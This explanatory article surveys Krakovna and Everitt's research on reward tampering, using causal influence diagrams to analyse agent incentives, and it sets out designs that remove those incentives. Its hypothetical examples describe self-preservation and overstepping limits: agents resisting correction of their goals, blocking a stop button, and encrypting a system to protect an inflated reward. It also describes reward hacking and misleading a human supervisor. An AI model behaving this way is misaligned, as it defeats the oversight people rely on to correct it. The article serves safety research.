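# Victoria Krakovna and Tom Everitt on Reward Tampering and Causal Influence Diagrams

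## What reward tampering is, and how a diagram shows what an agent gains

An AI system that learns by collecting reward may be able to raise its reward by interfering with the process that computes it. This safety problem is called reward tampering, and when it happens, a high score is no longer evidence that the system did the task its designers intended. Victoria Krakovna and Tom Everitt, safety researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote two papers together that use causal influence diagrams (CIDs) to analyse what an AI system gains by influencing its surroundings. A CID is a graph that shows what an agent decides, what it knows when it decides, and what it is trying to maximize.

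*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the main proposals for safe artificial general intelligence in this notation. Everitt, Ramana Kumar and Krakovna are listed as equal contributors. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains when an agent gains by tampering and which designs remove the gain. An earlier paper on faulty rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), treats every gap between the reward an agent observes and the true reward as a single problem, whatever the cause.

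### Rewards, rocks and diamonds

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent receives numerical rewards and chooses actions to maximize their total. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t, the world is in a state Sₜ, which yields a reward Rₜ, and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

The 2021 paper uses a small grid as its running example. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and one part of the grid is a goal area. The reward at time t is

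Rₜ = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area).

The agent collects this number at every step, so a diamond that arrives early adds to its total at each step until the episode ends, and a misplaced rock keeps subtracting from that total.

Work with MDPs normally assumes that designers can choose rewards so that maximizing them amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption. They separate the intended reward function, which would lead the agent to do the task, from the implemented reward function, the program or trained model that computes the reward. The implemented function is part of a larger reward process, which also includes the sensors that supply its input and often some way for the user to update it. In the grid, a computer has to count the diamonds, and the formula above leaves it out. Everitt and colleagues model agents that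 act in the same environment where the reward process runs. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details to later work.

### Tampering and gaming

In reward gaming, an agent earns unintended reward without touching any of this machinery. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post that Everitt co-wrote, describes an agent steering a boat in the game Coast Runners. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat instead went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The scoring program worked exactly as written, so the fault lay in what the designers had chosen to reward.

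The 2021 paper gives a partly hypothetical example of tampering. Some versions of Super Mario have a real bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making particular sequences of moves. A hypothetical capable agent uses this bug to set the score directly. This agent would be altering the reward process, whereas the boat only exploited it.

The 2020 post uses "gaming" in a wider sense. It defines specification gaming as any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Reward tampering is one of three challenges within it, alongside capturing the task in a reward function and avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain. The 2021 paper also treats specification gaming as the broader problem, but its definition of tampering excludes gaming a reward function. The two texts are compatible if "reward gaming" means only exploiting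 a flaw in a reward function without altering the function or the feedback that trains it.

Tampering is harder to identify when people are part of the reward process. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system whose objective is to satisfy its users' preferences. It could give good directions, or it could nudge users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn high reward, and the researchers concede in their post that there is no clear distinction between the two. Any definition of tampering as "inappropriate" influence has the same difficulty.

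The 2017 paper adds to the MDP a corruption function that converts the true reward of each state into the reward the agent observes. The paper therefore doesn't need to distinguish between the circling boat, a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel. It represents each case as a state with high observed reward and low true reward.

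Everitt and colleagues then proved that without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can do well in general. If rewards range from 0 to 1, every possible world has a mirror world in which each state's true reward is one minus its original value. The mirror world's corruption function undoes this flip, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. The shower robot, for example, cannot tell whether the corrupt reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. A policy that collects a true total of G over t steps in the original world collects t − G in the mirror world. Any agent's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

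The paper's remedies need extra assumptions. Richer data, for instance from observing a human supervisor, can sometimes deal completely with systematic sensor errors. Randomizing the agent's choices helps when good states far outnumber corrupt ones. A corruption function only records where the two rewards differ. A causal diagram can add whether the agent's own actions caused the difference.

### Building the diagram

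In a CID, each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from X to Y means that X may causally influence Y. The arrows never form a loop.

The states S₁, S₂ and S₃ are chance nodes, drawn as circles. Each represents the whole arrangement of the grid at that step, and arrows run from S₁ to S₂ to S₃ because where a rock lies depends on where it lay before. The agent's moves A₁ and A₂ are decision nodes, drawn as squares, with arrows from A₁ to S₂ and from A₂ to S₃. The rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃ are utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, and each has an arrow from the state at the same step. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of the rewards.

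The dotted arrows from S₁ to A₁ and from S₂ to A₂ are information links, which show what the agent knows when it decides. Every chance and utility node comes with probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing into it. A decision node has no preset probabilities, so the agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each move using only the information available through the information links.

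If the agent does not know whether rocks or diamonds earn reward, the modeller adds a chance node Θ for the unknown part of the reward function, with arrows to all three rewards and no link to any move. The agent has to infer Θ from experience, so the diagram also needs information links into A₂ from the earlier state, move and rewards. Those links would be unnecessary in the grid with a known reward function, because the current state already contains everything relevant.

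All this assumes that the system can fairly be called an agent. In the 2019 paper on frameworks, Everitt and colleagues adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They treat a system as an agent if modelling it as a reward maximizer predicts its behaviour well. A trained policy may receive no reward signal in use and still act as if it were maximizing the reward from its training.

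### Two rules for reading it

Under the 2021 paper's definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Influence runs only forwards along the diagram's arrows, so influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

In the grid, S₂ lies on the path from A₁ to R₂, so rearranging the rocks and diamonds can be an instrumental goal. Changing the starting arrangement S₁ cannot be one, because no action comes before it. Θ affects every reward, but no arrow leads to it from an action, so changing the reward function cannot be an instrumental goal in this diagram either. That conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate. A standard MDP treats the reward function as fixed, but if the reward function is a program on a computer the agent can reach, the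 diagram needs an arrow to it from the agent's actions. The 2021 paper's main model includes one.

The other rule is that if every path from X to a reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to make it more informative about something else. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, where they thank Krakovna for discussions or comments on drafts. A system recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. It cannot observe physical activity, only the step count from a fitness tracker. The step count affects fitness only through the recommendation, so the system gains nothing from a higher count in itself, but a more accurate count, say after a firmware update, would let it give better advice. Physical activity has its own path to fitness, so increasing it would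 be directly useful. This matters for tampering because, if a signal affects reward only by guiding the agent's later choices, the agent has a reason to make it more accurate and none to falsify it.

Both rules can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that one is present. If there is no path from X to Y, Y cannot depend on X, but an arrow only allows dependence, since the probabilities for Y may be the same whatever the value of X. If the grid gave the same reward in every state, for example, the diagram would look identical, but the agent would have no reason to prefer one arrangement of rocks to another. Showing that a goal is absent still helps a designer who wants to rule out tampering.

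### The instrumental control incentive

Making the path rule precise took more than one attempt. The fitness-tracker paper defined an agent as having an "intervention incentive" on X if it would gain from free control of X. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this definition includes things the agent cannot bring about. Under it, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, kept the older notion under its traditional name, value of control, and added the instrumental control incentive for variables that the decision can affect.

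The definition compares two quantities. Let U be the total utility, and let U[X as under d] be the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under some alternative decision d, while everything else responded to the decision actually taken. With one decision, there is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent has observed, if for every optimal policy

E( U[X as under d] | observations ) ≠ E( U | observations ).

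Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a more intuitive version in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility.

By the matching theorem, a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of functions and probabilities consistent with the diagram produces the incentive. The path is necessary because the agent can't change X without a path from the decision to X, and changing X doesn't affect utility without a path from X to a utility node. In either case the two expectations are equal. Conversely, for any diagram that has the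 path, it is possible to construct a model with the incentive, so no test based on the graph alone could rule out more cases.

### A recommender before and after

*Agent Incentives* applies the theorem to a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they do not want the system to make the user's opinions more extreme in order to make the user's clicks more predictable. The diagram contains the user's original opinions, a model of those opinions that informs the system, the posts the system shows (the decision), the user's opinions after seeing them, and the clicks (the utility).

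Posts influence opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the influenced opinions lie on a path from decision to utility and the diagram admits the incentive. To apply the definition to an example with invented numbers, suppose the only optimal policy shows a political post that leaves the user agitated, and an agitated user clicks on it six times in ten. The alternative d is an apolitical post, which would have left the user calm, and a calm user clicks on the political post four times in ten. The expected utility of showing the political post is 0.6, but it would be 0.4 if the user's opinions were what they would have been under d. The two values differ, so part of the system's reward comes through the change in opinions.

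The redesign replaces actual clicks with clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The diagram now has no path from the influenced opinions to the utility node, so the two expectations are equal whichever post the system shows, and the incentive to influence the user's opinions disappears. The system still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it still delivers content the user likes.

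This works only if the predictor estimates what the original user would click. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts offered one at a time, because otherwise its predictions could reflect the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. The posts may also still shift opinions as a side effect, which the definition deliberately excludes. The method shows whether an incentive exists, but not which of two incentives is stronger. It also needs the causal arrows to be right, and it works poorly when causal relationships change over time.

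### One decision or many

The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, while an agent in the grid decides at every step. One way to apply it is to treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, which *Agent Incentives* presents as adequate for an MDP. Everitt and colleagues note in their later post that the analysis then no longer shows which action an incentive belongs to, and that it works only with a single agent. The alternative is to hold all decisions but one to fixed policies, although real policies adapt. The short proof that no path means no incentive still holds with the other policies fixed, so the path rule has firm support in that direction, which is the one safety arguments use. The theorem gives less support to the information rule, because that rule needs at least two decisions, since a single decision cannot change what the agent observed before making it.

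Later, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, gave the first complete graphical test of whether observing a variable can be valuable in diagrams with several decisions. The test deletes, one by one, the information links that give the agent nothing new about rewards it can still affect with the decision at hand. Deleted links can never carry valuable information, while any remaining link from a chance node can do so in some model of the diagram. The result requires a "soluble" diagram, in which the agent can always choose its best rule for a decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. A diagram is soluble if the agent remembers all its past observations and actions.

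That result does not extend the theorem on instrumental control. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), still states its complete criteria for incentives in single-decision settings. It does include a section on several decisions, though, and makes partial progress towards an information test for diagrams that are not soluble.

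## June 2019: the main proposals for safe AGI drawn as diagrams

Proposals for safe AGI usually describe which components to train and how they should interact. In the June 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues call this a framework. Their definition covers any way of building or training an AI system, or of placing it in an environment, so that it learns or achieves some goal. Frameworks are hard to compare when they start from different concepts. For example, reward modeling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) both have an agent learn what a human wants, but it takes some work to see how they differ.

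The paper compares frameworks before algorithms because implementation details can hide patterns shared by intelligent systems within a framework. An agent's behavior depends on its training algorithm and its exact task, but if a framework rewards the agent for misleading its supervisor, a better training algorithm may only make it better at misleading. A diagram can show this problem before anyone has chosen an algorithm.

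The researchers draw all the reinforcement learning proposals in the paper as variations on the MDP diagram. If the agent sees only part of the state, for instance, they add observation nodes and remove the information links from the states. If the agent can alter its reward function, they give that function its own node at every time step. The later paper on reward tampering builds on this change.

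### Reward modeling and CIRL

In reward modeling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, human feedback trains a model of the reward while the agent acts. The feedback can consist of preferences between behaviours, demonstrations, numerical rewards or sketches of how the reward should vary. Let Θ now stand for the human's preferences, which the agent cannot observe. The feedback Dₜ and the reward Rₜ are then

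Dₜ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ; Θ)

Rₜ = M(Sₜ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁)

where G is the process that generates feedback and M is the reward model trained on all earlier feedback. In the recursive version, previously trained agents help the human to judge the behaviour of more powerful ones. Everitt and colleagues count these helpers as part of G.

CIRL, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, puts the human and the agent in the same environment. Both try to maximize the same rewards, but only the human knows what they are, so the agent has to infer them from the human's actions Hₜ. The reward depends directly on the state and the human's preferences.

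| | Reward modeling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the human supplies | Feedback Dₜ | Actions Hₜ |
| How preferences reach the reward | Through the feedback | By a direct arrow from Θ |
| What the human's contribution affects | Later rewards | The next state and what the agent knows |
| Whether the agent sees its reward | Yes | Never |

Reward modeling has a path from A₁ through D₁ to R₂, so under the path rule, influencing the feedback can be an instrumental goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid from the rocks-and-diamonds example contains five rocks and one diamond. Accurate feedback trains M to give a reward of 1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, so the agent can get at most 1 per step. If the agent can make its supervisor mistake rocks for diamonds, M may learn to give 1 for either, and the agent can then get 6 per step. The arrows alone do not distinguish this trick from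 ordinary training, where the agent also influences the feedback because the human judges its behaviour.

The same trick would fail in CIRL, because confusing the human does not change Θ. Five rocks in the goal area would still lower the reward by 5 per step, and the agent would have made its own evidence about what it should do less reliable. The agent can still gain by influencing what the human does, because there is a path from A₁ through S₂, H₂ and S₃ to R₃. It might clear a route so that the human can push in a diamond, or set up a choice that reveals which object the human prefers. It might also stop the human from doing something the agent considers a mistake.

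A CIRL agent never sees its rewards, so it may be unsure how much reward it has accumulated even at the end of the episode. It has no displayed score to inflate, and it has a continuing reason to watch the human. But the approach depends heavily on how the agent interprets what it sees. The diagram describes an agent that knows its framework, including how the human's actions depend on Θ. An agent with a wrong theory of human behaviour could become confident about the wrong preferences, and someone looking only at the arrows would not notice.

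The direct arrow from Θ to the reward is also hard to implement, because no machine can read a person's preferences directly. Reward modeling provides a signal a computer can calculate, but the agent may be able to influence the feedback from which that signal is learned. CIRL protects the reward in the diagram, but its designers must build an agent that reasons correctly about a reward it cannot observe.

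### Answers that make themselves true

The paper's other main group is question-answering systems. A user might ask such a system to predict a share price, make a diagnosis or compare climate policies. Everitt and colleagues see some safety advantages in these systems because they do not act on the world directly or plan far ahead.

In ordinary supervised learning, the system receives a question and gives an answer, and its reward depends on whether the answer matches a label. In the diagram, arrows run to the reward from the answer and from the state of the world that supplies the label. The training labels come from an independent source, so no arrow runs from the answer to the state, and the system cannot raise its reward by changing the state. After training, it keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on the outcome, even if they do. Theorem proving has the same structure when a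 program checks the proof.

If the label comes from events that happen after people have read the answer, the diagram gains an arrow from answer to state, which completes a path from answer through state to reward. For example, a stock-price system might predict that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the system earns full reward for accuracy.

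As an invented example, suppose a healthy company's shares trade at 100 and the system earns 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. The expected rewards are as follows.

| Forecast | If nobody reads it | If traders read it |
|---|---|---|
| "About 100" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Zero" | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The honest forecast is "about 100". But a system rewarded for matching what happens after publication earns more by forecasting "zero", because publishing that forecast causes the collapse it predicts.

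Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle would earn its reward according to the column in which nobody reads the forecast, so it would answer "about 100". Everitt and colleagues draw this proposal as a twin network, which places the actual world beside a counterfactual copy. In the actual world, people read the answer and react to it, so the arrow from answer to state remains. Nobody reads the answer in the copy, and only the copy's state has an arrow to the reward. The oracle may still move the share price in the actual world, but doing so does not increase its reward. Everitt and colleagues expect the same approach to help with incentive problems in many other settings.

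A counterfactual oracle needs some way to learn what happens when nobody reads its answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes a design by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke in which a subsystem occasionally erases the answer before users see it, providing the cases needed for training. Holtman also points out that people who ask about future dangers want warnings that prove false because someone acted on them. An oracle rewarded for predicting what actually happens would lose reward by giving an effective warning, but a counterfactual oracle would not.

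If users who see a blank screen consult a second oracle, the first oracle has to predict a world shaped by the second one's answer, which makes its own answer harder to interpret. In a variant by Holtman, the erasures happen only in the system's internal model of the world, so users never lose an answer, but the system has no real examples of a blank screen to learn from. Holtman suggests it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, since such an answer is about as uninformative as a blank screen.

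The twin network also assumes that the answer cannot affect the scoring program. If an unread answer could still corrupt that program, the diagram would again have a path from the answer to a falsely high reward.

### Debate, amplification and services

No one can check the answers to some questions in time. A user might have to follow advice on climate change for 100 years to learn whether it was good. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems recommend different answers and criticize each other's, and the system that convinces the user earns the reward. Every path from a system's statements to its reward passes through the user's judgment. Each system therefore has an incentive to persuade the user, and telling the truth helps it only if the truth is more persuasive. Everitt and colleagues accept that the winning answer may be wrong, but they consider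 debate a powerful way for users to find flaws in an answer.

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), from Paul Christiano and colleagues, breaks a hard question into easier ones. Existing systems answer these, and the user combines their answers into an estimated answer to the hard question. A more powerful system trains on that estimate as if it were the correct label, and can then help produce labels for its successor. The new system's answer does not affect its own label, so this version of IDA avoids the self-fulfilling path during training. The new system's accuracy depends on the estimates, and their errors can pass from one generation to the next.

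Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) spreads the work across many systems. One service might model the world while another plans and a third makes decisions. Each has limited resources and a short-term goal, and its output can become another's input. In the diagram, every service has its own decision and utility nodes, which show what it maximizes. But Everitt and colleagues concede that the services as a whole do not fit naturally into an agent-centred view.

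The proposals also differ in how much they specify. IDA specifies the training target in some detail, while in CIRL the agent infers preferences from human actions by an unspecified method. Part of the difference between their diagrams therefore comes from the level of detail. Comparing reward modeling with CIRL is more informative because they address nearly the same task.

### Assumptions behind the diagrams

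Every diagram relies on the intentional stance. Everitt and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that optimization is central to most AI methods and that many safety problems arise when optimization becomes too powerful. They also expect the stance to fit AI systems better as the systems become more advanced.

They acknowledge that the stance hides some problems. Analysing a rational agent's incentives reveals little about the errors of a system with limited reasoning ability, or about inputs an attacker designs to make a system fail. It is also hard to draw a system that becomes less goal-directed through accident or self-modification.

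Their claim that a trained policy still acts as if it were maximizing its training reward is not always true. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end. A diagram with the coin as the source of reward would describe the training correctly but predict the wrong behaviour. Similarly, a missing path in a diagram can rule out an incentive for an agent that maximizes the training reward, but a system that has learned a different goal may still have that incentive.

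*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar, Everitt and others, tries to replace part of the modeller's judgment with evidence. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. To test a recommender, for example, an experimenter could change how posts affect clicks and see whether the system starts choosing different posts. If it does, that is a reason to draw the posts as a decision and the clicks as what the system maximizes. The experimenter has to let the system adapt after the change, perhaps by retraining it, because a frozen policy would show no response. This makes the test demanding for a large system, but it lets experiments correct a modeller's view of where the agent is.

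What a diagram shows also depends on how the modeller combines or splits variables, even when the arrows match the real causal relationships. An MDP with a single state node can accurately represent a world in which the agent can rewrite its reward function, because the function can count as part of the state. But pushing a diamond and rewriting the function then follow the same path from action to state to reward. The diagram shows the risk of tampering only when the modeller draws the reward function as a separate node.

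The researchers omit the reward model M from their reward-modeling diagram to keep it simple, and draw arrows straight from the feedback to the rewards. They cannot omit Θ, the human's preferences, because it is a common cause of all the feedback. Without Θ, the diagram would not explain any agreement between pieces of feedback beyond what comes from one influencing the next. The researchers also considered drawing the earlier agents in recursive reward modeling and IDA as agents in their own right, but found that this complicated the diagrams and added little insight.

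### Holtman's two diagrams

Everitt, Krakovna and their co-authors hoped that others would apply the notation to further proposals. In the second half of 2019, Holtman began trying to draw diagrams of indifference methods, which aim to make an agent neither seek nor resist certain events, such as someone pressing its stop button. Earlier versions of these methods added a balancing term to the reward. Holtman reports that drawing the diagrams was "much more difficult than initially expected", and that he developed and abandoned several notations.

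He eventually gave up the balancing terms and used two diagrams for each agent. A learning-world diagram shows the agent in its real environment, where it records its observations. A planning-world diagram shows the model in which it looks for the best action. At each step the agent uses its record to predict how the environment behaves, finds the best policy in the planning world, and takes that policy's action in the real world. Designers can therefore make the planning world differ from reality on purpose. For a stop button, they build a planning world in which pressing the button does not stop the agent. The agent then has no direct reason to protect itself from the button, although the button still works in reality.

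A single diagram has no separate place for the agent's mistaken beliefs. Holtman's version shows the difference between what the agent believes and what is true, and where the learning system enters. It also helped him find incentives that remain after the direct one is gone. An agent that makes paperclips might threaten people to make them help it. If it predicts that people will give in more readily once they can't reach the stop button, it has an indirect reason to block the button. In another of his designs, the agent is indifferent to the signal from a terminal through which people can correct its reward function, but it might still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. A node for the signal doesn't represent the value of the object that sends it. Part of Holtman's suggested remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and keep cheaper metal nearby.

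### Later use of the diagrams

Carey judged in 2024 that causal models of incentives had succeeded in organizing research. He cited Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2022), who unified several safety concerns as incentives to control "delicate" parts of the environment, such as users' preferences or training data. They also grouped various proposed solutions as path-specific objectives, which reward an agent only for effects it produces through approved causal paths. In a toy model, using such an objective reduced how often a recommender changed its users' preferences.

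Carey found far fewer attempts to use the ideas in practical systems, partly, he thinks, because of the knowledge they require. To stop a recommender from exploiting changes in its users' preferences, a designer needs either the system's own causal model of those changes or data on how the preferences would have developed without the recommender. Such data can be expensive, and most leading systems at the time did not use explicit causal models. Jonathan Richens and Everitt (2024) gave some grounds for hope by proving that an agent must learn the causal structure of its environment to perform well across a wide enough range of changes to it. Carey replies that real systems do not cope with every possible change, and that any causal knowledge they have may be spread across millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read or edit it.

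He recommends that researchers start from a particular safety problem and use the diagrams where they help, instead of developing new incentive concepts and then looking for applications.

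## August 2019 to March 2021: when an agent gains by changing its reward function

Everitt and Hutter were the only authors of the reward tampering paper when it first appeared in August 2019. They thanked Krakovna and Kumar, among others, for discussions and suggestions. The same month, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter explained the main idea in a blog post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. Krakovna and Kumar became authors with a rewrite in February 2021, which the four finished in March. The journal *Synthese* published the paper that November.

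The 2019 text divided tampering into three types, in which the agent interferes with the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or its input. The rewrite has two, because it treats feedback tampering as part of reward function tampering. That type now covers any change to the implemented function, or to its feedback, that the designers assumed would not happen. For example, suppose a user trains a robot by pressing a button on its head. If the robot bangs its head against a wall to press the button, it is tampering with its reward function.

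The rewrite also replaced "tampering incentive" with "instrumental goal". In 2019, a suitable path in the diagram was enough to establish a tampering incentive, but such a path is necessary and not sufficient for an instrumental goal.

The assumptions behind the results, previously scattered through the text and a footnote, became explicit. The graded definition of corrigibility (an agent's willingness to accept correction) disappeared. Under that definition, a weakly corrigible agent has no reason to stop the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also keeps the means of correction working and avoids hard-to-reverse actions that the user may later object to.

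### The reward function as part of the world

The model divides the state of an MDP into two parts. Sₜ describes the ordinary world at time t, including the positions of the agent, rocks and diamonds. Θₜ holds the current settings of the implemented reward function, and Θ* holds the settings the user intends. A fixed formula R gives

observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ*).

In the grid, the settings are the values of each diamond and each rock in the goal area. The user intends a diamond to be worth +1 and a rock −1. The agent can change Θₜ, for example by stepping on a tile that flips a setting.

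At time k, a standard agent maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

where m is the last step. It can raise this sum along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, by moving objects, or along A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, by changing how the formula values them. Two rocks in the goal area give −2 under the intended settings. If the agent flips the rock setting, the same two rocks give +2.

The 2019 text describes a hypothetical program that administers a computer system and notices that one variable in memory tracks its reward almost perfectly. The program raises the variable far beyond its normal range, then starts encrypting the system so that nobody can lower it. The designers could try to isolate or encrypt the variable first, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that such defences would hold against increasingly capable agents. They look instead for designs in which the agent gains nothing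 from changing the variable.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Their main remedy is current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. At time k, the agent maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Every term uses the present settings Θₖ instead of the later settings. An agent that now loses reward for rocks therefore scores a future with two rocks in the goal area as −2, even if it could flip the setting before the rocks arrived. It might prefer different present settings, but no action at time k can change Θₖ. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function.

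The agent needs query access, which means it can use the current reward function to score states it has not visited. This is often feasible, since the function is usually a computer program. If an agent instead learns to predict rewards from experience and steps on the flipping tiles by accident a few times, an accurate model will predict that stepping on them leads to high rewards, and the agent will then plan to do it.

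Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid where the agent could push words that set the rules, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. There were more rocks than diamonds, so the agent could earn the most reward by pushing the reward word and collecting rocks. A standard agent soon learned to tamper. The current-RF agent did not, and it collected less observed reward but did much better at gathering diamonds. It had separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds, and the current rule determined which one it maximized. The experiment shows that the principle works when the designers can tell the agent exactly how to read its reward function.

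### Agents that consider or ignore later changes

A current-RF agent can still undo its own work. If its settings reward rocks until time t and diamonds afterwards, it may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency (TI), and the agent's plans depend on whether it takes TI into account.

A TI-considering agent does. It plans backwards from the last step, working out what it would do under each possible setting of its reward function. For its first action, the diagram contains the path

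A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃,

where the settings Θ₁ determine R₃. If the agent wants a diamond in the goal area at step 3 and needs its second action to put it there, it has a reason to make sure that Θ₂ still rewards diamonds. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that agents have this kind of reason to preserve their goals. It protects the reward function from accidents and attackers, but it also gives the agent a reason to resist a user who wants to correct a mistake.

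A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions will serve its present reward function. In the diagram of its beliefs, A₂ maximizes reward under Θ₁, so knowing Θ₂ would not improve that choice. The information link from Θ₂ to A₂ can therefore be removed, which leaves no path from Θ₂ to the rewards the agent is maximizing. The agent thus has no reason to cause or prevent a change in its reward function. In reality, A₂ will follow Θ₂, so a correction by the user takes effect.

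The agent is also indifferent to harmful changes, so it will walk over a tile that reverses its objective if the shortest route crosses it. It will also take actions that a later correction could not undo. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that can start an unstoppable diamond-making process. Even if the agent predicts that the user will want only a million diamonds, it starts the process because its present reward function rewards every extra one. In the 2019 terms, this agent is weakly corrigible but not strongly corrigible. Penalizing such actions in the reward function could help, but the designers would have to foresee what to penalize.

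An agent can also acquire one of these attitudes by accident, through its learning algorithm. SARSA updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, and may produce TI-considering behaviour. Q-learning uses the action that currently looks best, and may produce TI-ignoring behaviour.

### Three assumptions

The argument for the TI-ignoring agent needs all three of the assumptions that the 2021 paper states.

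- **Private:** the reward function affects later states only through the agent's own actions. This fails if others can read it and respond. In games where programs inspect each other's code before making a deal, changing one's reward function may secure a better deal.
- **Uninformative:** later settings tell the agent nothing that would help it achieve its present objective. This fails if, for example, a user raises the reward for diamonds after finding a new supply, since the update then reveals that there are more diamonds to find.
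- **State-based:** the score of a future state depends on Sₜ and the settings used to judge it, but not on what the implemented settings will be at that time. This fails if the present function pays a bonus whenever the later rock setting is +1.

If the reward function is informative, the TI-ignoring agent may have a reason to make updates more informative, but it still has no reason to falsify them. If the reward function is not private or not state-based, Θ₂ can have a path to reward that bypasses the agent's later actions, and the agent may gain by tampering.

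The other claims need fewer assumptions. One example is enough to show that a standard agent may tamper, and another is enough to show that a TI-considering agent may preserve its function. The claim that a TI-considering agent cares about later settings only for their effect on its own actions requires the function to be private and state-based. The two learning designs below also need those two assumptions, but not the uninformativeness assumption, because the agent is supposed to learn from the settings the user provides.

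### Learning the intended function

Current-RF optimization does not help the agent discover that its current reward function is wrong. In direct learning, the agent instead maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θ*) and treats the implemented settings, or the feedback behind them, as evidence about Θ*. As in CIRL, it gains nothing by falsifying this evidence.

The 2019 text calls this approach uninfluenceable reward modeling. The idea also appears in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), where Stuart Armstrong and colleagues liken uninfluenceable learning to Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. For any policy and any possible setting θ,

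E[ P(Θ* = θ | all observations) | policy ] = P(Θ* = θ).

The agent expects its future belief to equal, on average, its present belief. Suppose it thinks diamonds and rocks are equally likely to be what the user wants. If it asks a reliable expert, it expects a 50% chance of becoming certain of diamonds and a 50% chance of becoming certain of rocks, so its average belief in each stays at 50%. If it asks a fool who it knows always answers "rocks", its belief doesn't change, so only the expert is worth asking.

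All of this depends on the likelihood, the rule that gives the probability of each piece of evidence for each possible Θ* and each situation. The designers have to specify it by hand because the agent never observes Θ* and so cannot learn from data how evidence relates to it. They must also anticipate how the agent's own actions could distort the evidence. If they assume the fool is as reliable as the expert, contradictory answers from the two may leave the agent undecided. A worse mistake could make the agent so confident in the wrong objective that it ignores the user's updates. Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent ignore future changes to the likelihood when it plans, so that it would not resist corrections by the designers.

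The counterfactual design relies less on an exact description of the user's preferences. It maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θ̃), where Θ̃ is the settings the reward function would have had if a known safe policy had been choosing the actions. Such a policy might come from training an agent to a modest level of skill in an isolated simulation. The states are the ones the agent actually brings about, and only the reward settings come from the counterfactual history, as in the twin networks for counterfactual oracles. Tampering in the actual world does not change those settings, because they depend on what would have happened under the safe policy.

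This design needs a safe policy and a model that can predict what the user would have done if the agent had followed it. A correction the user actually gives affects the agent only if it changes that prediction. If the user objects to something that would never have come up under the safe policy, the agent may disregard the objection.

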